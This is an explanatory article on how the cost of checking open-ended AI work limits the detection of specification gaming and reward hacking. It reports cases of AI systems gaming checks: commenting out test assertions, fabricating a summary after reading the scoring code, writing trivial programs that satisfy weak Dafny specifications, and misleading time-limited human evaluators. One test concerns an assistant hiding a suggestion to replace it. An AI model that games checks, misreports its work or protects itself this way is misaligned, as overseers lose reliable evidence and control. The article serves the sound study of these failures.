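# How the cost of checking open-ended AI work limits the detection of gaming

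## What gaming is, and what it means to check a piece of work

In artificial intelligence (AI), gaming is behaviour that passes a check without doing what the check is meant to verify. Researchers also call it specification gaming, or reward hacking when it arises while a system trains on a score. Many early examples came from simulators and computer games, where they did little harm. AI systems now write software and research reports and carry out long series of actions on computers, and the people who receive that work rarely check all of it. They run some tests, open a few references and skim the log before deciding whether to accept it.

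*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives one standard definition of gaming as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking.

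### Proxy and aim

The Lego designers wanted a stack (the aim) but scored a height (the proxy, which is what a check scores). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the gap between a proxy and the aim, which it calls the "true reward". It calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some pair of behaviours, π and π′, in opposite orders: J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′), where J is a behaviour's expected total reward.

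Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, which the owner values equally. If the owner rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the check still ignores the kitchen, but a worse result can never score higher than a better one. An incomplete check is therefore not always gameable. A check that covers every room can still be gamed if it weights them wrongly. For example, the attic might be worth 1 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, while the check counts each as 1. The robot then scores higher for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen, although the first is worth 2.5 to the owner and the second is worth 3.

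The definition of "hackable" is strict. If a system may mix its behaviours in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every behaviour the same score. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes this as clearly too restrictive and calls for a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The criticism is fair if the aim is to judge whether a particular piece of work was gamed, because "hackable" means only that gaming could happen. For that purpose, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, use a working test that counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly.

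A loophole can be in a task's scoring or in the environment the model works in. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report finding both kinds in logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Some models commented out the assertions in a test so that it would pass. Others went online and found a later version of the code they were supposed to repair. In at least 4.8% of the logs from an internal cybersecurity benchmark, the model succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the specific flaw the task called for.

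### One bad reference, four histories

Suppose a charity wants to know whether free school breakfasts raise attendance, and asks an AI system for a report. Nobody there has weeks to spare for checking, so the charity scores drafts by the share of factual claims that have a reference with a working link. One draft has sixty references and gets a top score. For the claim that breakfasts raised attendance by eight per cent, it links to a real paper, but the paper is about test scores and has no attendance figures.

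The reference could have got there in several ways. The system may have opened the paper and misread one column of numbers as another, which is an honest error. It may have relied on the title without opening a paper it could have opened, which is careless. It may attach a plausible source to every number, supported or not, because the developer spent months reinforcing drafts with dense references. That is gaming without a plan. Or it may have registered that the paper does not support the claim, but cited it because it expected a reference to convince the charity. That would be strategic deception, which means misleading a checker as part of a plan.

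All four histories produce the same sentence with the same link, which passes the charity's check. Unlike error and carelessness, gaming happens because of the score. A misread column would have gone into the draft whatever the charity counted, whereas the reinforced habit exists because references earned points. Strategic deception can also be a means of gaming, when the lie is meant to raise the score, but gaming does not require it.

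Papers make these distinctions differently. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, lists deception as one of its five forms. *AI Deception* (2025) treats the two as separate because reward hacking concerns the act and deception concerns changing what somebody believes, though one can lead to the other. *HARVE* (2026), in its catalogue of reward hacking, lists legal arguments with invented sources separately from those padded with real sources that don't support them. The charity's problem is the second kind.

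*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts behaviour as strategic deception only if the system pursues an objective, represents in some way that misleading the recipient would advance it, and chooses its output on that basis. For now, the paper classes specification gaming as a side effect of training.

Research on people found long ago that a score can produce bad work even when nobody is scheming. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models competing laboratories whose researchers never cheat. Laboratories that publish more have their methods copied more, and sloppy methods yield more publishable results per year. In the model, methods got worse and false discoveries multiplied. The paper also includes a survey that found no improvement in the statistical power of studies over six decades, which it calls persuasive but not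 conclusive evidence. The mechanism, though, needs only variation, a score with consequences, and some way for high scorers to pass on their habits. Training a system on a score supplies all three. This effect is called selection pressure, and choosing the best-scoring of ten drafts also exerts a little of it.

The charity needs more than the report to tell the four histories apart, and it can start with a record of the work. If the record shows that the system never opened the paper, then the system did not misread it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from the developer Anthropic, had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and a loose automatic check would score the results. The model found the empty file, worked out from the scoring code that only the format counted, and made up a summary in the right format. That rules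 out an honest error. It is much less clear that this was strategic deception, because a format check has no beliefs and the record may not show any thought about a human reader.

Records also have gaps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for rule-breaking shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often wrote down no reasoning about the shortcut they took. When asked afterwards, they described the shortcut as wrong less than half the time. So if the record shows no plan, that is weak evidence that the model had none.

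Another way to look for gaming is to change the incentive and see whether the behavior changes. In one of the paired tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, an AI email assistant decides which messages its user should read. One of the messages is a colleague's suggestion to replace the email assistant in one version, and the user's Slack assistant in the other. If the model hides the first suggestion more often than the second, the difference counts as gaming. The charity could likewise stop counting references and see whether bad ones become less common. But a habit from training can persist after the instructions change, so it is better to compare systems with and without the training. In four pairs of models, the version with further reinforcement learning (training by reward) gamed between 32% and 170% more often than its predecessor.

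The direction of a system's mistakes can also help distinguish gaming from honest error. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deliberate deception even though both choices were random. The remedy is to compare falsehoods that benefit the system, such as denying a real trade, which protects the profit, with falsehoods that don't, such as confessing to a trade that never happened. In the charity's case, honest errors should sometimes lower the score, for instance when a well-supported claim loses its reference.

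If a system's mistakes tend to benefit it, the cause could still be either a reinforced habit or a plan. To tell these apart, the charity would have to vary what the reader can find out, for example by announcing that a librarian will open every link. If the system cites falsely only when nobody will look, it is responding to whether someone will check. According to Shkolnikov, even this would not show that the system devised the strategy itself, since the strategy may have come from its training data or instructions.

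Someone deciding whether to accept the report probably doesn't need to know whether the model meant to mislead. NIST takes this view of tests, holding that violating the evaluator's intent spoils a measurement, whatever the model intended. AISI likewise uses the word "cheating" without implying deceptive intent. *Reproducibility of science* begins with a firm line between fraud and poor method but ends up doubting that the line helps, because a researcher who keeps using methods known to mislead has accepted that they will. But someone trying to prevent the next bad reference does need to know, because the remedy depends on how the behavior arose. Shi and colleagues prescribe better training signals for a misleading habit, and limits on the system's objectives and on its awareness of its situation for a strategy.

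### Full checks, partial checks and their cost

A full check would settle whether the work does what the client wanted. For the breakfast report, that means opening all sixty sources, checking each against the sentence that cites it, looking for studies the report left out, and judging whether the conclusion follows. A partial check takes less effort because it examines only some parts of the work or some of its properties. A reader who opens five of the sixty references will probably miss the bad one but could find it by chance, whereas a program that only tests whether links work will always miss it, because its link works.

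Verification cost is the time, money, computation or expertise that a check of given thoroughness requires. Reading is the most visible part. Sixty papers at half an hour each take thirty hours. NIST reports that CAISI had evaluated so many models on so many benchmarks that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible, so it used AI reviewers.

The checker also has to know the field, because someone who doesn't could spend thirty hours on a trial without seeing that it measured attendance badly. Some claims can only be checked by running the work again, which is easy for a spreadsheet but very expensive for a two-year school trial. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the example of academic journals, which would like to know before acceptance whether a study will replicate but cannot find out in time.

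The last cost of checking is working out what the client wanted. The charity may have meant attendance across the school or only among the poorest pupils. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper from the developers of the Qwen models about training agents to write software, points out that people often cannot spell out their expectations until a counterexample exposes a gap. Careful reading cannot make up for that. The paper therefore holds that every test, scoring guide or model judge is only a proxy for what somebody wanted. People disagree about whether checking the work costs more or less than producing it.

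### Recall and precision

Two numbers describe how well a checker does. Say that it examines 200 reports, 20 of them gamed.

| | Gamed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker raises a warning | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Checker lets it pass | 5 | 170 | 175 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Recall is the share of gamed reports that the checker catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of its warnings that are correct, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Neither measure is very informative alone. For example, a checker that warned about every report would have perfect recall but a precision of 10%.

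The phrase "false positive" can refer to two opposite mistakes. For a checker that raises warnings, it means a false alarm. The Qwen Team use it for a wrong solution that passes the tests, and they class gaming as a special case of this second mistake.

Recall is also much harder to measure. Rechecking the 25 warnings will reveal the 10 false alarms, but finding the 5 misses means rechecking the 175 reports that were not flagged. AISI tested its automatic monitor against cases of cheating that people had found by hand, and still treats its rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by planting shortcuts in text games, such as a hidden file with the answer, and automatically recording whenever a model uses one. The resulting count is reliable for the planted shortcuts but leaves out any that nobody thought of.

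### What makes work open-ended

Work is open-ended when there is no single right answer to compare it with. Whether work is open-ended has little to do with its length. A second program can check a sum of ten thousand figures almost instantly by adding them again and comparing the totals. A one-page recommendation on whether to fund school breakfasts is harder to check, because several different recommendations might be good and a bad one may look just like them.

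Open-ended work gets harder to check as it gets longer, because every extra page or file adds choices that nobody specified. According to the Qwen Team, the specification for a large software project barely constrains the details of the implementation, and no set of tests written beforehand can cover them.

Most real work raises both open and closed questions. Whether a link opens is a closed question, even in the most open-ended report, and so is whether a function sorts a list correctly. Closed questions take little effort to check, so partial checks tend to consist of them, and scores tend to depend on the answers.

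When a full check of open-ended AI work costs more than anyone will pay, how much gaming gets past the partial checks people use instead? Can AI reviewers, or a clean test result before a system's release, give good reason to believe that little gaming goes undetected?

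## When checking is cheaper than producing, and when it is not

Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, while checking the finished grid takes about a minute. If most work were like sudoku, clients could check it fully and would have little reason to worry about gaming. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that a lot of work is quicker to check than to do, and that people can make more of it that way.

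His other examples are less clear-cut. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Answering one may mean visiting hundreds of sites, but someone with a candidate answer can search directly to check whether it fits the question.

The generation–verification asymmetry is the difference in effort between producing work and checking it, whichever is harder. According to Wei, preparation can make checking easier. A competition maths problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a programming exercise is quick to mark with enough test cases. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will settle some answers, but the marker will have to look up the rest.

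Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and he gives five conditions that make training easier:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- The checker can handle many solutions at once.
- The verdict closely follows the quality of the solution.
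- The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

One problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and scores them, works on problems like this.

The charity's count of working links is fast, works for any number of drafts and ranks them. It fails the fourth condition, but training on it would probably still go smoothly. So verifier's law describes how easily a system learns to satisfy a check, and that learning helps the client only if the check is good.

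Wei also lists tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following somebody else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Wei cites Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. His most extreme example is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. By Wei's reasoning, an AI system's research report is also an exception, because it is a long essay and its main claim may be as hard to test as the diet.

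### The halting example and the replies to it

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, disputes the claim that checking is generally easier than producing. He traces the intuition to computer science, where most experts believe that a computer can quickly check solutions to some problems but not quickly find them. Those problems belong to a class called NP, which is roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth objects that this makes the lesson much less impressive, because it applies only where checking is already easy.

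His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes running. Writing such a program is trivial, but no general procedure can check, for every program, whether it halts.

One commenter under the post replies that this makes only borderline cases hard to check. Someone who has to deliver a pile of sand more than six inches tall can deliver a twelve-inch pile. If they deliver one of 6.0000001 inches, the client can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Likewise, a client who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for a clearer one.

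Another reply is that the client should ask for a proof along with the program. In complexity theory, verifying a solution means checking a proof of it, and a client may refuse any proof that is too hard to follow. A different commenter gives the example of a semiprime, the product of two primes. A semiprime is easy to make but hard to recognise, because the checker has to factor it. If the producer hands over the two primes, most of the difficulty disappears. The producer often knows something that would make the check easy, and the client can require that information too. For the breakfast report, that could mean the exact passage that supports each claim.

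*Apodex 1.1* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating AI agents, applies a similar idea to AI reviewers. Each reviewer receives one claim, the evidence for it and the requirement the claim has to meet, and tries to refute the claim. A reviewer that had to redo the whole task could make new errors of its own.

Asking for evidence doesn't help when nobody can state what would count as a proof. A commenter on Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), imagines an AI system that offers a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for the buyer. The buyer could follow every step and still not know whether the proof's assumptions about the buyer's values were right.

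Another reply to the halting post raises a more serious problem for AI work, which is that checking becomes hard when an adversary, "possibly implicit", is looking for cases that will fool the checker. Sending back unclear work is then a poor defence, because the dangerous submissions look clear. Selection pressure can act as an implicit adversary, because it favours whatever passes the check.

The commenter who gave the sand example answers that somebody could point out the trick to the reader, who would then see it. The commenter cites entries from a contest for C programs with deliberately hidden flaws, which laypeople could recognise fairly quickly once shown where to look. The objection is that people would rarely notice the best-hidden tricks, so a lack of known examples proves little. Someone still has to find the trick, and readers of a contest entry at least know that it contains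 one.

Clients can also narrow what they accept. One commenter notes that most websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to verify that a piece of it is harmless. These sites offer a simpler format such as Markdown, which is harder to misuse. But users can also do less with Markdown, and a client who wants an inventive piece of software may not want to restrict the developer that much.

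In a 2024 post, Wentworth extends the argument to ordinary purchases. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice them when buying, so the makers had no reason to fix them. He contrasts this with the view he attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, that checking solutions is generally easy. One commenter objects that Wentworth is comparing a simple product with a check on all possible products. The commenter interprets the claim that checking is easy to mean that judging something usually takes less work than making something equally complex, and adds that buyers only need a purchase to improve their lives, even if someone with far more time could find improvements.

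That reply is a good argument for buying fridges but a weaker one for trusting a score, because a product can be worth having even if it has got worse in every respect that buyers don't examine.

### Which check, and whose time

Part of this dispute comes from treating finding a fault and ruling out faults as the same job. A single working attack shows that a program is insecure, but showing that it is secure means covering every attack, including those nobody has thought of. The commenters who call security easy to verify mostly mean that a correct report of a hole is easy to confirm, while those who call it hard mean that it is hard to confirm there are no holes. The charity could discover that one of the sixty references is bad in half an hour, but it would need the full check to certify the report.

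Some evidence suggests that finding faults can be easier than avoiding them. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 AI-written programs that an automated solver had proved vulnerable and asked each model to review its own programs for security flaws. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable, although they had written the flaws themselves. They missed the other 19 even though they had been asked to look for security problems. Because every program was vulnerable, the result measures recall but not precision.

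Whether checking is easier than producing also depends on how much certainty the client needs. A commenter under Wentworth's first post argues that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work, which depends on how reliable partial checks are. Another points out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would agree to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. Someone replies that nobody would write papers either if making an error carried that penalty.

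The difficulty of checking also depends on whether the checker compares the work with a written specification or with what the client wanted. In sudoku these checks are the same, because the rules cover everything anyone wants from a solution. They differ for Instagram, where a layperson can see that photos load but not whether the site protects passwords. One comment under the 2024 post describes a contractor who delivers a large piece of C code. Tools can prove that such code meets a formal specification, but stating what the client wants in the tool's language may take as much work as writing the code, or more.

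Tests are a common substitute for a full specification, and their value depends partly on who wrote them. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) reports that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, and that the tool usually generates tests together with the code. Such tests are not independent evidence that the code is correct, because if the tool misinterprets the request, it can repeat the error in both the code and the tests, and the tests will still pass.

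Finally, checking can take computing time or expert time. Adding two 900-digit numbers again to check the sum is as much work as adding them the first time, but a computer does either almost instantly, so repeating the work isn't a problem. Checking a program by reading it can take hours from one of the few people who understand the system. An organisation can usually buy more computing power within days, but it can't train an expert that fast.

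In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray summarises an economic model of this shortage by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu. In the model, AI makes work cheap to produce, but time and experience limit how much of it people can verify. Catalini adds that the supply of checkers may shrink even as the amount of work to check grows, because people learn to judge work by doing entry-level jobs that AI is starting to take over.

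### The claim that the asymmetry has reversed

*The Verification Horizon* claims that checking code used to be easier than writing it, but that the reverse is becoming true with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. Models now reason better, and the software around them lets them run commands and edit whole projects, so it has become easier to get a sophisticated candidate solution than to establish reliably that it is right. The Qwen Team adds that training makes this worse, because a model trained on a proxy for the client's intent learns to exploit the places where the two differ.

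This can happen even if checking has become no harder. Suppose an engineer used to spend a week on a change and a colleague spent half a day reviewing it. If an agent now produces the change in ten minutes, the same half-day review takes far longer than the work. The claim is therefore plausible when effort is measured in expert hours. It often fails when effort is measured in computation, since running an existing set of tests can still take less computation than having an agent write the code. The paper's experiments compare ways of rewarding agents and preventing them from gaming the rewards. They show that reliable checks are hard to build, but they don't compare how long checking and producing take, so the claimed reversal rests more on argument than on measurement.

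The team also cites Rice's theorem as independent support. The theorem generalises the halting result by showing that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about what the program does. But this argument has the same weakness as the halting example. The theorem rules out a method that works on arbitrary programs, and a client can insist on a program that comes with a proof.

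The paper's account of what a good check needs is more useful. The Qwen Team judges checks by three properties. A check is scalable if it is cheap enough to use as often as training requires. It is faithful if it reflects what the user wants rather than a narrow substitute. It is robust if its verdicts stay faithful on unusual or adversarial work, and while a model trains against it. The team assesses the common checks as follows.

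| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of what the user wants | Relatively |
| AI judges | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit them |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

These are generalisations, and "relatively" covers a wide range. In the team's own training runs, agents often passed the tests by shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. AI judges are also more reliable on some questions than others. When the team had them assess coding tasks, they had much more trouble telling whether the tests matched the instructions than whether the instructions were clear. The expert row is also too optimistic if Wentworth is right about his furniture. Still, the table shows why adding more of one kind of check may not help. A thousand extra tests of whether a web page loads will not reveal that its layout is confusing.

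The paper concludes that no fixed check will last and that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as models improve. Formal proof looks like a possible exception, because a proof checker doesn't become easier to fool when the model gets stronger.

### What a machine-checked proof leaves to be checked

A formal proof shows that a program meets a specification on every allowed input, including inputs that no tester would try. Dafny, for example, is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes a precondition, which states what must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true afterwards. The verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies the postcondition whenever the precondition holds.

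Until recently, the obstacle to proving software correct was the work of writing the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a day of expert work for each line of code. Kleppmann expects AI to write such proofs soon, which would replace most of those expert hours with computation. It wouldn't matter if a model often produced nonsense, because the proof checker would reject it. The checker is a small, verified program, and getting an invalid proof past it is virtually impossible.

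Kleppmann acknowledges that the difficulty would move to the specification, since someone must know that the proved properties are the ones they care about. He thinks this is progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. That is probably true of most software, but a specification can still take a long time to write. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, mentions a project in advanced mathematics where a team of experts needed a month just to translate the statement of one key theorem into a proof language.

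A model trained against a sound verifier can earn reward without solving the task, as Tan's own experiment shows. He gave a model programming tasks with Dafny specifications and rewarded it mainly for code that verified, with some credit for code that merely compiled. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but this was not reliable evidence of a large gain in skill. When Tan read some of the answers, he found that the model's entire program for a task called Cowbell Packing was an instruction to return 0. The verifier correctly accepted it because the postcondition required only that the result be zero or more, but the program did nothing that the task's author wanted.

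Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. The specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan classes both this and the cowbell case as specification hacking, but a client would view them differently because the cowbell program gives wrong answers. The farm program gives the right area, so it fails only as an exercise in working out the method.

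Tan based his diagnosis on the five tasks he had logged at each checkpoint, so it identifies ways of gaming but doesn't measure how much of the gain came from them. He next had an AI model score tasks for how faithful their specifications were, how much of the solution they leaked and how difficult they were. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed. Training on those raised the held-out reward to a peak of 0.247, but it later fell to 0.097. Gaming doesn't explain the whole difference between the two runs, because the new tasks came from a wider range of sources and the filter also removed easy ones.

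The nonnegative postcondition was not a freak. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, found the same one in a task about adding rungs to a ladder, which a benchmark had labelled as having a strong specification. They define strength mathematically. Let P(x) be the precondition on an input x, and let Q(x, y) be the postcondition relating the input to an output y. The outputs that the specification allows for x are

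A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}.

A specification is strong if A(x) contains exactly one output for every x that satisfies P, and weak if A(x) contains more than one output for some such x. These definitions exclude specifications that no input or no program can satisfy. In the ladder task, A(x) contains every whole number from zero up, so its specification is weak.

Silva and colleagues show that a specification is weak by producing a second program that also verifies and an input on which the two programs disagree. For a ladder with its only rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also verifies. Anyone can recheck this by running Dafny, so the fault is easy to confirm even if it was hard to find. They show that a specification is strong by having Dafny prove that any two results the specification allows for the same input must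 be equal.

They examined 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks and classed 3,323 (85%) as weak. In one benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Verified systems outside the benchmarks have had similar problems. Silva and colleagues recount how researchers disabled the part of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, that stops it from carrying out the same request twice. The altered system still passed verification because the specification did not require that protection.

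A high rate of verified programs can be even more misleading. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method for generating Dafny programs and ran it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. For those, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but nothing general about whether the program gives the right answer. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report the results, since the method's prompt never asked for postconditions.

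Their own system requires each proof to refer to a separate specification, but 11% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though a faulty test or an error in translating the program from Dafny to Rust could also make a program fail.

An AI system that writes both the code and its specification can also make a proof succeed by weakening the specification. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes how, when code and specification are produced in separate steps, repeated revisions can weaken the specification until it no longer captures the intended behaviour. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) compared specifications that the model Kimi-K2.7-Code wrote itself with reference specifications that covered every requirement. The model's Rust programs verified equally often with both,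 but the share that both verified and covered the requirements was 34 percentage points lower with the model's own specifications. Independent reference specifications help, but they need checking too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in the proof language Lean, found clauses in the reference specifications that ruled nothing out.

One remedy is to look for flaws in the specification before relying on it. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which applies formal proof to real software issues, had AI agents write programs that would satisfy a specification while doing something the issue forbade. Two incorrect programs passed verification, which led to a rewrite of the specification. Another surprising program also passed, but it turned out to be a legitimate solution that passed the hidden tests. Both kinds of program meet the specification, so the verifier can't distinguish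 them, and someone who knows what the issue required has to judge.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the compiler and the machine. Silva and colleagues mention that the verified C compiler CompCert relied on a description of one processor that omitted a size limit on an instruction field. A proof that is valid for the described machine may therefore not hold for the real one.

Making every specification strong would not solve the problem either, because a strong specification can still require the wrong output. A weak one can be exactly right. For example, if a client wants any route under ten miles, the specification should allow many routes. Specifications for open-ended work have to be weak because they must accept every good answer, and somebody still has to judge whether they also accept bad ones. Nobody yet knows how to write such a specification for a recommendation on school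 breakfasts.

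## Why a partial check lets gamed work through

The charity can't afford a full check of its breakfast report, and it can't write a specification that would make one unnecessary. It has to decide on the basis of what it has time to look at. The argument that gamed work will then get through has four premises:

1. A full check costs more than the client will spend.
2. The client therefore accepts or rejects work on a partial check.
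3. Selecting work by that check favours whatever satisfies it, including gamed work.
4. No further check that the client can afford covers the rest.

If all four hold, the client accepts some gamed work. The client can't tell how much from the acceptance figures, because they count gamed work that passes the same as sound work.

This conclusion is modest, because "some" could mean one report in a thousand, which most clients would tolerate. The seriousness of the problem depends on how much a partial check misses and how much selection multiplies it.

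### Opening ten references out of sixty

Suppose 3 of the report's 60 references are false, and someone at the charity picks 10 at random and reads them properly. The report passes if all three false references are among the 50 that nobody opens. The chance of that is 50/60 for one of them, then 49/59 for the next and 48/58 for the last. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (50 · 49 · 48)/(60 · 59 · 58) ≈ 43%.

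| References opened | Hours, at half an hour each | Chance of finding a false one if 3 are false | Chance if 1 is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 23% | 8% |
| 10 | 5 | 43% | 17% |
| 25 | 12.5 | 81% | 42% |
| 48 | 24 | 99% | 80% |

To have an 80% chance of finding a false reference, a checker has to open 25 of the sixty references if three are false, and 48 if only one is. Opening 48 takes about 24 hours and opening all sixty takes 30, so sampling saves little time for a client who is worried about a single bad reference.

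Now suppose the charity receives 1,000 reports, of which 200 are gamed in this way, with three false references each. If the charity opens ten references per report, it catches about 85 of the gamed reports and accepts about 115, along with all 800 sound ones. About 12.5% of the accepted reports are then gamed, down from 20% before the check.

The charity would see only that it had accepted 91.5% of the reports. It would see the same figure if 51% of the reports had one false reference each, and 47% of the accepted reports would then be gamed. Counting false references would hardly help it tell the two cases apart, because false references would make up 1% of those it opens in one case and 0.9% in the other. A random sample of references can be used to estimate the share of false references well, but not the share of gamed reports. It also can't reveal problems outside the references themselves,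 such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

### What selection adds

A client who asks for several drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one can raise the share of gamed reports, which we have treated as fixed so far. Suppose each draft independently has a 10% chance of being gamed, and gamed drafts always score highest. With 16 drafts, the client gets a sound one only if all 16 are sound, which has a probability of 0.9^16, or about 19%. The other 81% of the time, the client picks a gamed draft.

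Checking ten references afterwards doesn't undo the effect of the selection. If each gamed draft has three false references, about 72% of the reports that pass will be gamed, compared with 6% without the selection.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that gamed drafts score highest. That assumption is plausible when the score counts references, because false support is easier to add than real support. On a pass-or-fail check, though, a gamed draft can't score higher than an honest one that passes. If all gamed drafts and half of the honest ones pass, and the client picks at random from those that passed, the chosen draft is gamed 18% of the time. If every honest draft passes too, the figure is 10%, the same as if the client had picked at random without a check.

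Training repeats this kind of selection many times. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses the process mathematically for models trained on automatic pass-or-fail checks. If the check accepts a share p of attempts, and a share q of those are gamed, then the share of attempts that are both accepted and sound is p(1 − q). If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 50%, the score improves a lot, but the share that is both accepted and sound falls from 45% to 40%.

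They prove that training raises the score while lowering correctness over some period exactly when, at some moment,

p · q̇ > (1 − q) · ṗ,

where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted work shifts towards gaming, and the right side is the correctness gained because the check accepts more work overall. The proof assumes an idealised, noise-free form of training and a check that never rejects a correct answer.

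Two effects determine whether the gamed share, q, grows. Gaming tends to reinforce itself, because gamed answers contribute to training in proportion to their share of accepted answers. Learning the task can also change q, because whatever makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may also make gamed answers more or less likely relative to correct ones. If gamed answers become less likely relative to correct ones, this second effect can outweigh the first, so q doesn't have to grow.

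### People with three to ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on whether this happens with human checkers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a score that predicts human approval. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run their own tests.

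Wen and colleagues could compare these verdicts with much more thorough ones. For the passages, they had answers from several readers with no time limit, and for the programs they had an average of 34 tests per problem. The training scores came from less thorough checks. A program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests. For the questions, they used two scoring models, one based on the general preferences of chatbot users and one on human judgements of this kind of argument.

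Training raised approval in all three setups, while correctness barely improved.

| Setup | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general score | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific score | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

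The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen them. The wrong programs also became harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on testing. In one example, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried, although it passed just 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

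Later work casts doubt on much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. It also never gave the passage to the scoring models. A model trained under these conditions can learn to write convincing answers but not correct ones.

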